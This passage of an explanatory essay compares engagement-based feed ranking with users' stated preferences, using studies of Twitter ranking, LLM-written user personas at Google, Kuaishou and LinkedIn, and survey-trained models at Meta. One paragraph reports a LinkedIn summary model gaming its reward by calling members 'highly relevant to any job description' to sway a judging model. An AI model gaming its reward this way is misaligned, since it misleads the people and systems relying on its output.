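| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Better posts | 0 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 10 | 11 |
| Padded posts | 0 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 10 | 4 |
| Moreish posts | 5/6 | 0.8 | 2 | 10 | 0 |

With better posts, the viewer stays longer because there is more worth watching. Padding might split one watch repair into a dozen episodes. The viewer deliberately watches them all to see the finished watch, but each is worth less. With moreish posts, the viewer sees the same five good posts as before, then an average of five more that cancel out the value of the good ones. Platforms usually evaluate a change with an A/B test, which shows two versions of the feed to randomly chosen groups. In a test that measured only session length, these three changes would look equally successful.

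If the platform made the posts even more moreish, raising p to 0.9, the unwanted part of the session would grow to nine posts and the net value would be −4. The viewer would stop opening the app, so the average session would go from ten posts to none. Kleinberg and colleagues connect this to the familiar case of a heavy user who suddenly quits "cold turkey". They prove that if a platform can change only moreishness, engagement is highest at the setting where the user's net value is zero.

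Moreishness isn't always harmful, since a post that grabs people may also be a better post. Suppose value rises with moreishness, so that v̄ = 2 + 0.8p, with q still at 0.8. The net value then climbs from 5 at p = 0 to 6 at p = 0.5. It falls back to 5 at p = 0.75 and reaches zero at about p = 0.9, where the session is longest, at 13.6 posts. Raising engagement therefore helps the viewer up to p = 0.5 and harms them after that. Because session length rises throughout, it can't be used to detect the turning point.

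Kleinberg and colleagues also prove a general result. If the posts that maximise engagement differ from those that would serve the user best, then they are either more moreish, or have a longer span and a lower value. The padded feed is an example of the latter, and it doesn't require any lapse of self-control. When posts vary little in value and none is very moreish, maximising engagement works well. If p never exceeds α, and every post's value lies within β of some typical value v₀, the user loses at most

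2β × (posts in the best possible session) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

With α and β both at 0.05, a typical value of 2 and a best session of five posts, this comes to about 0.6, while the best session is worth about 5. So the case for trusting engagement depends on the posts available, and a platform can't establish it by measuring engagement more precisely.

All this shows that engagement can mislead, but not how often it does. Kleinberg and colleagues didn't estimate p, q or v̄ for any real service. They also treat System 2's preferences as what the user really wants, which is open to dispute. Someone who planned to watch restoration videos for ten minutes and happily watched for an hour may have been wrong to plan only ten minutes. And the model concerns how much people watch, so a feed could satisfy System 2 perfectly without representing why the user likes restorations.

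### Comparing what people do with what they ask for

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) tried to measure both kinds of preference in the same people. They recruited Americans aged 18 to 24 who used social media for news. Each had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and respond as they normally would. Half the posts came from low-quality sources, such as conspiracy pages and strongly partisan sites, and half from fact-checkers, science magazines and trustworthy news outlets. The participants then saw eight different posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed.

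Participants gave significantly more coins to the high-quality sources but didn't engage significantly more with them. This gap between the two measures comes from a final sample of only 20 people. Kim and colleagues deliberately left out four others who showed no gap, because they wanted to interview people who had one, so the study can't estimate how common the gap is.

The threshold for having a gap was also low. A participant qualified by engaging with a low-quality post after giving that kind of content one coin or none. By this standard, 34 of the 38 people who reached this stage of the screening had a gap. But ten coins spread evenly over eight posts come to 1.25 each, so someone who gives a post one coin is close to neutral about it. Most categories had only one post, so a response may also have reflected that particular post more than its source.

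In interviews, participants arranged 15 posts into an ideal feed for an invented person, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. Kim and colleagues compared these feeds with the same posts ranked by how much engagement they had originally received on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled that ranking even less than random orderings did, with four exceptions. Two of those four participants reasoned as a company would and tried to keep the user on the site, and the other two wanted a trustworthy feed but couldn't tell which sources were reliable. The comparison is weak evidence about personalised feeds, since the engagement ranking was the same for everybody.

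*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study that audited Twitter's ranking in February 2023. The researchers recruited 806 American users, many of whom took part more than once. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based feed would have shown, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked about every tweet, including whether the person wanted to be shown tweets like it.

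The table lists some differences between the engagement and chronological feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how much users typically differ from one another.

| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
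| Reader wants tweets like this: all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this: political tweets only | −0.18 |

The engagement feed's political tweets also left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. Across all tweets, though, people wanted the engagement feed's selections slightly more than the chronological feed's. With "yes" counted as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, the averages were about 0.53 and 0.51. For political tweets they were 0.47 and 0.52, so people still said yes much more often than no to those from both feeds. The audit therefore supports the claim that this ranking did worse than date order at choosing political tweets, but not the broader claim that engagement ranking serves people things they don't want.

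Milli and colleagues note that Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent longer on the service with the engagement feed than with the chronological one. The answers from Milli and colleagues' participants barely favoured the engagement feed, so time spent would have suggested a clearer winner than those answers did.

The political result warrants some caution. The engagement feed included more tweets from accounts the reader didn't follow, so part of the dislike may have been of strangers' tweets rather than of how the feed ranked familiar accounts. The participants were younger than Twitter users overall, and 56% were Democrats. They also had to consider every tweet, including those they would normally have scrolled past.

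Two further studies fit this picture but add little weight to it. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let people set how strongly their feed should favour each of 19 values. The resulting order was almost uncorrelated with the engagement order, with an average correlation of 0.06 on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. But values aren't interests, so the correlation might have been low even if the engagement ranking had served everyone's interests perfectly.

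The other is an experiment, described by Northwestern University (2026), that compared an engagement feed with a chronological feed and a redesigned feed, which favoured constructive discussion and held back toxic posts and very frequent posters. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed the participants every week. The redesigned feed reduced people's exposure to toxic content, and they still enjoyed the platform. This suggests that people hadn't needed the toxic posts to enjoy it, however much engagement those posts attracted.

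### Do people misreport what they want?

Those who trust behaviour can reply that these studies compare it with a less reliable measure, what people say they like. People often don't know what they like, and their answers change with their mood. In the mock-feed study, one young adult remarked that many users have no strong preference, and another that a person might feel liberal on some days and not on others. Kim and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to establish anyone's true preferences.

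The objection works well against general questions about what someone would like to see, but less well against the Twitter audit, where people judged a specific tweet they had just read. Mistakes and changes of mood would also have affected tweets from both feeds, and the audit depends only on the difference between the feeds. They could explain that difference only if they led people to misjudge the engagement feed's political tweets in particular.

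Wanting to look good might have this effect, since the engagement feed's political tweets were angrier and people may not like to admit that they enjoy such tweets. But another part of the audit counts against this explanation. From the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated, Milli and colleagues built a new feed of the ten that person most wanted. It was less angry and less hostile than the engagement feed, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from having fewer tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Tweets attacking the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed. People trying to appear fair-minded would presumably have rejected those too.

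In a related result, the feed based on stated preferences was less partisan than the engagement feed, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. This gives less reason to hope that stated preferences would produce a more balanced feed. Both results suggest, though, that people answered honestly.

Answers that make participants look good are a bigger problem for the mock-feed study. Most people know they are supposed to prefer accurate news to conspiracy theories. Kim and colleagues tried to reduce this pressure by not labelling the categories in the coin task and by having participants design a feed for an invented 18-year-old. But participants may choose what they think an 18-year-old ought to read, which may not be what they would want for themselves. The study is therefore better evidence of people's standards than of their tastes.

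### Can return visits correct for impulse?

A more promising reply is that platforms should keep relying on behaviour but choose behaviour that involves more thought. Someone who spends an hour absorbed in a feed and regrets it may not come back the next day. Milli and colleagues mention a proposed recommender that uses the timing of people's return visits to estimate whether its recommendations match their more reflective preferences.

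In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a platform that counted visitors as well as minutes could distinguish better posts from padding and moreish posts. People differ in what their time elsewhere is worth, and each person opens the app only if they expect its net value to be positive. With the numbers from the earlier table, the starting feed attracts everyone whose time is worth less than 2 per post. Better posts raise that limit to 2.1, padding lowers it to 1.4, and moreish posts lower it to 1. All three changes produce sessions of ten posts, but only better posts bring in more people.

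The correction assumes that System 2 alone decides whether to open the app. A notification, a link from a friend or habit can bring someone in without much thought. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out habit, although other research suggests that it may be a major cause of overuse. If the feed also changes what people want over time, a return visit is even harder to interpret.

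Return visits are also imprecise. They may show that a week of posts was worth coming back for, but not which of several hundred posts made it so. A ranking model needs a score for each post, and to get one from return visits it has to find small statistical differences among very large numbers of users. This is feasible for common types of post, but there may never be enough data for a taste that few people share.

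Platforms can also test for impulse more directly. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest adding a screen that proposes a break, which gives System 2 a chance to take over. If many people leave then, the posts before it were probably moreish. Platforms can also ask people how satisfied they were with a session and compare the answers with how long the session was. This works even with a survey far too small to rank posts by. Satisfaction eventually rises with session length if the posts' span is greater than their moreishness, and eventually falls if it is smaller. Meta's survey for Reels is also used in the ranking itself.

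Better behavioural signals can help a good deal in separating impulse from deliberate choice, but they are less useful for telling one deliberate choice from another. The person afraid of having ruined a watch and the person who doubts the vinegar method might both sit through a break screen, finish the video and come back the next day for more. To recommend different videos to each of them, a feed would need data on what the video claims and some indication of why each person was watching.

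## The case that language models can name the interest behind the behaviour

Suppose the worried viewer next opens a video called "What water does to a watch movement". Anyone who saw both titles would guess that this viewer had got a watch wet and regretted it. Supporters of language models argue that a feed can now make the same guess, because a language model can interpret what posts are about and use general knowledge of why people seek them out. *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026), by a team at the Chinese shopping platform Taobao, criticises behavioural models for capturing which items appear together "but not the intent behind them".

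A little arithmetic shows what general knowledge could add. In the first invented split for the vinegar video, pleasure accounted for 50 percentage points of the finishes, fear for 5 and doubt for 5. Suppose the second video attracts 1% of those who enjoyed the first, 20% of the frightened and 5% of the doubtful. Among people who watch both:

P(fear | both videos) = (5 × 0.20) / (50 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.05) = 1 / 1.75 ≈ 0.57

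Fear explained only one finish in twelve before, but it is now the most likely motive. Behavioural logs don't record motives, so they can't be used to estimate the 20%, but a language model has trained on many accounts by people who damaged something precious. Its answer reflects similar associations, although it doesn't carry out this calculation. If those associations are wrong, the error may never show up in the logs.

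*OneReason Technical Report* (2026), from Kuaishou, says that a user's intent is "never directly observable" and describes inferring it as abductive reasoning, which looks for a plausible explanation but can't prove it. Kuaishou's earlier models gained no significant advantage from reasoning in words before recommending items. The new model did, after engineers trained it to connect item codes with their meanings and to organise a user's history into interests.

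A language model also doesn't need other users with the same taste, since it might connect the watch restoration with the pan restoration from their titles alone. People describe their interests more finely than catalogues do. In interviews for *Large Language Models for User Interest Journeys* (Christakopoulou, Lalama and colleagues, 2023), a Google study, one participant began with "gardening" and ended with "designing hydroponic systems for small spaces". In the accompanying survey, half the respondents said they used the search bar most to pursue such interests, and only 20% named the recommendation feed.

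### From a watch history to a written persona

Google has since put the idea into use. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for a video platform with billions of users. For each eligible user, the system writes a "persona", a list of inferred interests in ordinary language.

The system starts by removing videos that the user reported as a bad experience and sorting the rest into groups. Wang and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. One groups videos that look and sound alike. The other, which comes from the 2023 study, groups them by meaning. It gives each video a set of "salient terms", words and two-word phrases taken from its title, description and other text, each with a weight between 0 and 1. It then goes through the history in order and compares each video with the groups formed so far:

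similarity = Σ (video's weight for a term × group's weight for it) / (length of the video's vector × length of the group's vector)

The video joins the closest group if the two are similar enough, and otherwise starts a new group. Each user gets their own groups because the same video can belong to different interests for different people. A video about cooking with herbs might be part of one person's interest in Mediterranean cooking and another's interest in their herb garden.

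The threshold can determine whether the language model identifies the restoration viewer's interest in repair. Suppose the watch restoration has a weight of 0.8 for "watch" and 0.6 for "restoration", the pan restoration 0.8 for "cast iron" and 0.6 for "restoration", and a watch unboxing 0.8 for "watch" and 0.6 for "unboxing". The watch restoration has a similarity of 0.36 to the pan restoration and 0.64 to the unboxing. With a threshold of 0.5, the unboxing joins the watch restoration and the pan restoration goes in a separate group. The model has to name one interest for each group, and the obvious name for a watch restoration and a watch unboxing is "watches". With a threshold of 0.1, the default in the 2023 study, all three videos end up in one group, and the model has a chance of identifying the repair work.

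Next, the system puts a few titles from each group into a prompt. Titles worked better than full descriptions, which often contain advertising and music credits, and better than salient terms, which were too broad. The prompt tells the model it is a "brilliant video topic summarization expert", gives worked examples, and asks for an interest and a reason for each group. Grouping made the answers much more specific. For one user, the model answered "bengali tv shows" when given a plain list of titles, but named particular series, such as "icche putul" and "bojhena se bojhena", when the titles were grouped.

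In the same answer, the model proposes three new interests for each one it has summarised. Each should be related to the summarised interest but offer something new. Wang and colleagues included these proposals to weaken the feedback loop. For the restoration viewer, bookbinding would be a good proposal and luxury watches a poor one.

Large models wrote better summaries than small ones but cost too much to run for billions of people. Google therefore used distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. The large model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, produced summaries and proposals for tens of thousands of users, using several prompts for each. The small model, Gemini Nano, learned to produce both in a single step. Nano followed the instructions correctly in 0.07% of cases before this training and 99% afterwards. In an automatic comparison, its exploratory interests still rated slightly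 lower for creativity than the large model's.

When someone visits the platform, the system looks up their stored persona. If it is missing or out of date, the system generates a new one in the background for the next visit, so nobody has to wait. For each request, the system randomly picks one summarised interest and one exploratory interest and finds videos close to them in meaning. A behavioural model then chooses the videos from that set nearest to the user's embedding, and these are ranked alongside other candidates as usual. Because the persona is in plain language, a platform could let users read and edit it.

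### What the surveys and the live test measured

Wang and colleagues surveyed thousands of American users. Each saw three videos from one group in their own history and, if they remembered watching them, rated the group's label. Over 80% said the label summarised the videos very or extremely closely, and 71% were strongly interested in seeing more videos about it. In a second survey, 57% preferred the personas to topics from a knowledge graph, a database of named things and the relations between them. Another 20% rated the two equally.

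The second survey is more informative because it compares the personas with a baseline. People who have watched three videos about watches might well want more under any sensible label, including plain "watches". People may also accept a vague description of themselves that would fit almost anyone, as they do with horoscopes. Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025), in *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, tested for this at the music service Deezer. They gave 64 employees twelve profiles based on their own listening, mixed with five based on other people's. The employees rated their own higher, so the profiles did contain something personal. But more rap in a profile lowered its rating and more metal raised it, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's tastes.

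A profile can seem accurate to a user without improving their feed. *SciNUP* (2025), a paper on recommending scientific literature, cites a music study that found only a weak correlation between how well people thought a profile represented them and how well it worked for recommendations.

Google's dissatisfied users mostly complained of four kinds of error:

- The persona missed some of their main interests.
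- It inferred an interest from sporadic activity.
- It included interests they no longer had.
- It repeated the same interest under different labels.

The live test ran for over 30 days and compared the new system with the existing feed. Watch time rose by 0.04% and the number of active users by 0.03%. For someone who watches an hour a day, 0.04% is about a second and a half. This adds up across billions of users, but it is a small effect for a system meant to supply an understanding that behavioural models lack. Most of the gain came from casual users, which fits the claim that language models are most useful when there is little behaviour to learn from.

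Videos found through exploratory interests received 40.91% fewer impressions than those found through summarised interests, but people were 13.6% more likely to watch them when they were shown. Wang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the ranking model scores unfamiliar material too low. The model may also have shown only the most promising exploratory videos, in which case people would have been less likely to watch the rest. Together, the figures imply that exploratory interests led to about a third fewer views overall (0.59 × 1.136 ≈ 0.67).

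The gain is also hard to credit to well-named interests. In the offline studies, grouping by meaning produced better labels than grouping by sight and sound, and the survey used groups based on meaning. The live test used the audiovisual groups, which Wang and colleagues call ill-suited to producing nuanced labels. The approval of over 80% was therefore for labels made differently from those in the live test. Picking interests at random also brought back old ones that the normal feed had neglected, and a platform could do that without a language model.

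The audiovisual groups might suit the restoration viewer better, though, because two videos of hands scraping off rust look and sound alike even if one shows a watch and the other a pan. A label such as "patient repair" probably wouldn't have scored well in the offline study, because labels were scored by how close they were to topics users had clicked.

### Training the description on behaviour

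Gemini Nano learned to imitate another model's summaries, but some newer systems are trained to write descriptions that predict what the person will do. *RECAP* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes one for Kuaishou's short videos. It feeds a language model the captions of up to 500 videos that a person watched, in batches of 50. After each batch, the model lists the known interests that have reappeared and any new ones, along with the videos that support each. A new interest needs at least two such videos. Fixed rules then update the profile, which holds at most eight interests, and remove stale ones. These rules address two of the complaints from Google's users, about sporadic and outdated interests.

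During training, the model writes several versions of a profile update. A separate model scores each version by how well it predicts which later videos the person watched and which they passed over, and the training favours the highest-scoring versions. Raw viewing records are a poor guide, since people also watch things out of inertia. Zhao and colleagues therefore had another language model guess from each person's recent history which of two videos that person had watched. They discarded about 35% of the records because the guesses were wrong too often.

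Cleaning the records changed what the profiles described. For one user who watched a lot of tarot videos about relationships, the version trained on raw records mentioned dramatic visuals and tarot readers who address the viewer directly, while the version trained on cleaned records emphasised emotionally charged predictions about past relationships and possible reunions. The full system, which had also learned from a stronger model's examples, grouped tarot, horoscopes and relationship advice as guidance about healing, independence and self-worth. A language model reviewed a larger sample and found that training on cleaned records shifted the profiles from describing what the videos contain towards describing why people watch them.

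The tarot profile comes close to what "patient repair" would be for the restoration viewer, because it names a purpose that several topics serve. But Zhao and colleagues did not ask this user why they watched, either directly or through the reviewing model. Someone who watches tarot readings to laugh at them could have received the same profile. The cleaning may make such mistakes more likely, because it discards viewing records that a language model finds hard to explain. Those are more likely to include the records that would reveal an unusual reason for watching.

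The prediction scores suggest a similar problem. Zhao and colleagues tested how often a profile ranked a video the person had watched above one they had passed over, where guessing would score 0.5. Their training raised the score from 0.752 to 0.760 on cleaned records, and from 0.587 to 0.589 on raw records, which include the behaviour that the language model couldn't explain. Adding the profiles to Kuaishou's existing retrieval model still raised average time in the app by 0.139% in a seven-day test on its overseas service.

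LinkedIn trains a model to write user profiles in a similar way for its job search. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that condenses a member's career details, searches and job applications into a short summary. It earns a reward when a larger model can predict from the summary whether the member will apply for a job. An untrained model's summaries predicted clicks no better than LinkedIn's hand-made features, while the best summaries from a trained model improved the prediction score by 3.5%. In a two-week live test, the click rate rose by 1.48% and applications by 1.2%. Twenty employees who read their own summaries rated them about 4 out of 5 for both content and accuracy.

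One version of the reward backfired by producing summaries that described the member as "highly relevant to any job description" in certain fields, which swayed the larger model without telling it much about the member. LinkedIn's task is also easier than a video feed's. People search for jobs because they want one, so the summary only has to identify which job, while the reason someone watches a restoration video isn't known in advance.

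Taobao's engineers found that words can also be too broad for retrieval. Earlier versions of RecGPT described what a shopper might want in phrases such as "rotating adjustable badminton racket stand", which match a large and varied set of products. RecGPT-V3 adds semantic IDs that carry information from co-engagement. For random pairs of shoppers, the product categories suggested by the phrases overlapped by 11.36%, compared with 4.61% for the IDs. *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* attributes the greater overlap to the shared general knowledge behind the phrases. That knowledge lets a language model interpret a short history, but it also makes the model's descriptions more typical.

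### Is a finer topic a reason?

Google measured accuracy by asking survey respondents how closely the label summarised "the topic of these videos". People can answer that without considering why they watched. A label that names a Bengali series is more specific than "bengali tv shows", but it still describes a topic. One person might follow the series for its lead actor, another to talk about it with an aunt, and another to practise Bengali. All three could rate the label extremely accurate, but only the first would be pleased to see the actor's new film in another language.

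A more specific topic can even lead away from the underlying interest. "Restoring 1960s Swiss watches" is narrower than "restoration", and a search for videos close to it would be less likely to find the pan or the chisel. Google's system favours topics at several stages, from the wording of the prompt to the clicked topics used to score its output.

There is also direct evidence that a written description misses much of what holds people's attention. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet the captions of two short videos and asked which one a viewer had watched at length. It was right 53.5% of the time, or 59.4% when also given the viewer's history, compared with 50% for guessing. Pictures contain some of the missing information. When Jung and An trained a smaller model to predict which videos earned more likes per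 view, adding text derived from the frames raised its accuracy from 71.8% to 79.1%.

The best reply to the objection is that it applies to the questions Google asked, not to language models in general. An engineer could ask for the mood or purpose that connects several groups of videos, and the tarot example suggests that training can bring descriptions closer to this. Models can also look for an appeal that isn't mentioned in a video's title. *PI-MLLM* (2026), a study of "oddly satisfying" videos, prompts a model to judge the emotion that a silent five-second clip evokes, using cues such as smooth and repetitive motion. Such a description could connect the watch and pan videos even if their titles shared no words. The line between a topic and a reason is also not always sharp. If the label were "restoring ruined things by hand", a viewer who called it an accurate topic would also be confirming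 the underlying interest.

This reply works well when the reason for watching is visible in the videos, but less well when people watch the same video for different reasons, since the *PI-MLLM* prompt asks about the emotion of a "typical viewer". Meta's system in Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), *NEXT*, has the same limit. It identifies what a video leaves unresolved, such as an unanswered question or an unfinished story, and searches for a video that resolves it. The system raised watch time by 0.53% in a live test. After the vinegar video, it might find a watchmaker's test of whether vinegar damages the dial, which both the worried viewer and the doubtful viewer would welcome. But because it links one video to another, it would suggest the same test to the viewer who only enjoyed the cleaning.

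Inferring an individual's reasons requires evidence about that individual, and is difficult even with rich evidence. *MultivationBench* (2026) tested whether leading models could infer characters' motives from a sequence of story scenes and revise their answers as the story unfolded, and found that this remained challenging. A watch history usually contains far less evidence than a story does. If the worried viewer and the doubtful viewer have watched the same videos for the same length of time, a language model has no basis for writing them different profiles, even with extensive general knowledge about people.

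## The case for asking users

A platform could tell the worried viewer from the doubtful one by asking them. Supporters argue that platforms spend enormous effort guessing at answers people could give in seconds. Without asking, a platform can only estimate which interests people endorse. But asking has practical difficulties, since most people ignore the question, the few who answer may be unusual, and people wouldn't put up with a question after every post.

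Some platforms ask a small sample of people about individual posts and use the answers to adjust everyone's ranking. Others show each person a list of the interests the system has inferred and let them edit it.

### One question about one video

Facebook began asking people "Is this post worth your time?" in 2019 and used the answers to help order posts (Gupta, 2021, *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*). For Reels, Meta now picks viewing sessions at random and asks "To what extent does this video match your interests?", with answers from 1 to 5. The company collects thousands of answers a day and uses them to train what it calls the User True Interest Survey model.

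Raw answers would mislead, because keen viewers are probably more willing to reply. Meta therefore weights the answers to correct for whom it asks and who responds. The usual way to do this is to give each answer a weight of

1 / (chance of asking this person × chance that this person answers)

Suppose a platform asks 1,000 people whether a watch restoration video matched their interests, and 900 are casual viewers and 100 are watch enthusiasts. If 1% of the casual viewers and 10% of the enthusiasts reply, the platform gets 9 answers from casual viewers and 10 from enthusiasts. Three of the casual viewers and nine of the enthusiasts say the video matched their interests, which is 12 out of 19, or 63%. But each casual viewer's answer represents 100 people and each enthusiast's represents 10, so the corrected figure is (3 × 100 + 9 × 10) / 1,000, or 39%. This correction works only for differences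 the platform can observe. If irritated viewers reply more often than contented ones with the same history, the 39% is still wrong.

Even with good weights, the answers cover a tiny fraction of what people watch. Meta therefore left the main ranking model unchanged and trained a small model on top of it. Its inputs are mostly the main model's existing predictions, such as the chance of a like, plus some new features describing the user's behaviour and the video. It outputs the probability that the person would call the video a match. Before training, Meta reduces the five-point answers to yes or no, which removes some of the noise.

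In its simplest form, a model like this would be

P(match) = σ(b + Σ w(action) × P(action | viewer, post))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, as it did in Bayesian Personalized Ranking, and training on the survey answers sets b and the weights. Take the chisel video, with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and the quarrel about watch repairs, with 6% for each. If training arrived at b = −1, a weight of 8 for likes and −10 for replies, the chisel video would have a 62% chance of being a match and the quarrel 25%. X's weights put the quarrel first using the same predictions. The survey answers have settled how much each action is worth as a sign of interest, which engineers otherwise have to decide for themselves.

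This design also limits what the feed can learn from the answers, because two viewers with the same inputs get the same score. The small model can learn that replies usually go with a poor match, but it can't identify a viewer who loves arguing about watches unless something else in the inputs distinguishes that viewer.

### How much better the survey model predicts

Meta compared the new model with its earlier interest heuristics, which were rules for guessing whether a video matched someone's interests. Precision, the share of predicted matches that people confirmed, rose from 48.3% to 63.2%. Recall, the share of all matches that the method found, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%, and overall accuracy rose from 59.5% to 71.5%. The 48.3% is the precision of the earlier rules, so it doesn't show how well likes or watch time would have predicted interest by themselves.

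Together, these figures imply that people called about 39% of the videos a match. For every 1,000 answers, the results would be roughly as follows.

| | Earlier heuristics | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted a match, and the person agreed | 178 | 260 |
| Predicted a match, but the person disagreed | 191 | 151 |
| Missed a match | 215 | 133 |
| Correctly predicted no match | 416 | 456 |

A method that always predicted "no match" would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rules. The survey model is clearly better, but more than a third of the videos it predicts to be matches are not.

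Meta uses the model's score in the final ranking formula, which modestly boosts videos with high scores and moves down those with low scores. It also uses the scores to reorder people's interest profiles and to train retrieval models, so the survey answers affect which candidates reach the ranking stage. In live tests with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also reports more niche videos and fewer generic popular ones.

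The rise in engagement is evidence against the idea that a platform must lose activity to serve stated interests. The better ratings are weaker evidence that the model captures people's interests, because Meta trained it to predict answers to much the same question. The question is also ambiguous. The viewer who has just soaked a grandfather's watch in vinegar could honestly give the vinegar video a 5, since nothing interests them more that evening. Meta says that a good match involves audio, production style, mood and motivation as well as topic, but a single number doesn't show which of these the person had in mind.

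### Asking about satisfaction

Kuaishou instead asks users "Are you satisfied with this video?" in a one-tap questionnaire below the video, where they can answer "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" or "Uncertain" (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). Li and colleagues argue that questions about interests capture fairly long-term tastes, while theirs captures the experience of the moment. Asking both could separate some motives that look identical in the logs. A frightened viewer might say that the vinegar video matches their interests but that they aren't satisfied with it, while someone who enjoyed the cleaning would probably say yes to both.

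The questionnaire appears on about 0.5% of video views, and under 2% of those lead to a response, so there is fewer than one answer for every 10,000 views. If engineers added these answers to the ordinary training data, the behavioural records would swamp them. Kuaishou's engineers therefore gave the answers their own part of the model. The main model has an internal description of a viewer and a video, h, to which a small learned correction, c, is added. One branch predicts behaviour and another predicts questionnaire answers, and both receive h + c. Training on behaviour can change h but not c, and training on the answers can change c but not h.

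A further training step uses pairs of videos, one that satisfied people and one that didn't, to bring the main model's ranking closer to users' survey answers. The final feed uses only the main model's score, whereas Meta keeps the survey model's prediction as a separate term in its ranking formula.

In a seven-day test in two parts of the app, the share of satisfied answers rose by 0.93% and 0.53%, and dissatisfied answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%. Watch time rose by about half a percent in both. Li and colleagues also compared the answers with behaviour. People who said they were dissatisfied with a video had engaged with it less than they usually did, and satisfied people had engaged more, which suggests that people weren't tapping at random. But a survey is most useful when its answers differ from what behaviour suggests, and an average correlation doesn't show whether the answers are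 right in those cases.

Kuaishou shows the question only after someone has watched seven seconds or half the video, so people who swipe away at once never see it. The answers are useful for finding videos that people keep watching but don't enjoy, but they don't represent everyone who saw the video.

Surveys can also help a platform avoid showing people what they dislike. *USM* (2024) describes a model that corrects for bias in survey answers and uses them to limit unpleasant experiences. After its launch on a large platform, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%.

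### A list of interests that people can edit

A survey answer shows that the viewer liked the watch restoration, but the viewer never learns what the system inferred from it. An editable interest profile shows them that inference. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind Instagram's "Your Algorithm", a settings page that lists a person's inferred interests. Parts of the system have run at Meta for more than a year, and it now serves four areas of Instagram and Facebook.

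CLEAR begins much as Google's personas do, with a language model that generates descriptions of a person's interests in ordinary words. Its input is a selection of the person's recent activity, chosen to cover a range of topics. The system then checks each proposed interest against the person's history with two searches. The first embeds the phrase in a space built from co-engagement and looks for past events close to it. The second compares the phrase with the content of the posts. The events that either search finds are the interest's support, and an inferred interest needs at least three of them to stay in the profile.

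The threshold makes profiles less complete. Guo and colleagues compared profiles with a reference list written by a language model. When they raised the minimum support from zero events to three, the share of profile interests that matched the reference rose from 69.9% to 77.4%, but the share of reference interests that the profiles included fell from 46.2% to 28.7%. Even if the language model proposed "patient repair" for the restoration viewer, CLEAR would leave it out until the viewer had watched a third repair video.

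The system can also use this support to remove duplicates. If the same videos support both "watch repair" and "vintage watches" for one person, the system can treat the two as one interest for that person and keep them apart for somebody else. Repeated interests were one of the complaints about Google's personas.

People can remove an interest, promote it or add a new one. The system stores these edits separately from its own inferences and gives them priority. An inferred interest can expire when the behaviour behind it fades, but an interest that someone adds stays until they change it. An added interest doesn't need past events to support it, because the person may want to start something new.

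Suppose the viewer adds "patient repair of old things". The system looks for candidates in several ways:

- It searches for the words themselves, along with rewritten versions that reflect the rest of the viewer's profile.
- It looks for posts whose embeddings are close to the phrase's embedding.
- If some of the viewer's past videos fit the phrase, it looks for posts that appealed to the same people as those videos, and keeps the ones whose content also fits.
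- A generative model can propose further candidates.

Candidates that pass a topic check join the ordinary ones before ranking, so the chisel video can be ranked even if the usual retrieval would never have found it. Ranking temporarily favours posts that match the new interest, and the system can reserve a few top positions for them. It also counts how many matching posts the viewer has seen recently, including those from ordinary recommendations, and holds back further ones if the count gets high. In a six-day test, updating this count in real time and recalibrating the limits led to a 15.4% reduction in a measure of days on which one interest flooded the feed.

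### Did people recognise themselves?

Meta asked 393 users to judge the interests on their lists. They called the interest accurate in about 88.5% of 7,261 ratings. This is a more direct test than Google's main survey, because people judged whether a label described them, rather than whether it described a group of videos.

In 41% of the rejections, people said they had viewed that sort of content without having a personal interest in it. In another 29%, they said the interest was a passing one, and in 21%, that they had no personal interest at all. The 41% is direct evidence that people can watch content that doesn't interest them, but few interests were rejected, so these cases make up only about 5% of all the interests rated. The rate could be higher in the underlying feed, since the list contained only interests that had passed several filters.

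An accurate list of interests can still be incomplete. In a separate test, Guo and colleagues compared the first ten interests proposed by Meta's small language model with lists that users had confirmed and extended. About 81% of the proposals were correct, but they covered only 29% of the interests on those lists, partly because ten entries can't cover a long list. Users may also accept a label as accurate without wanting more posts about it. The viewer who replies to every argument about watch prices might agree that "watch industry disputes" is accurate and still wish the feed would stop showing them.

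### What an edit changes in the feed

An edit matters only if it affects what people see. On Instagram, the average user received a matching video on the same day for 79.6% of the interests they had just declared. In samples of the videos that the system had attributed to declared interests, a separate AI model classified 87.2% of the showings as on topic.

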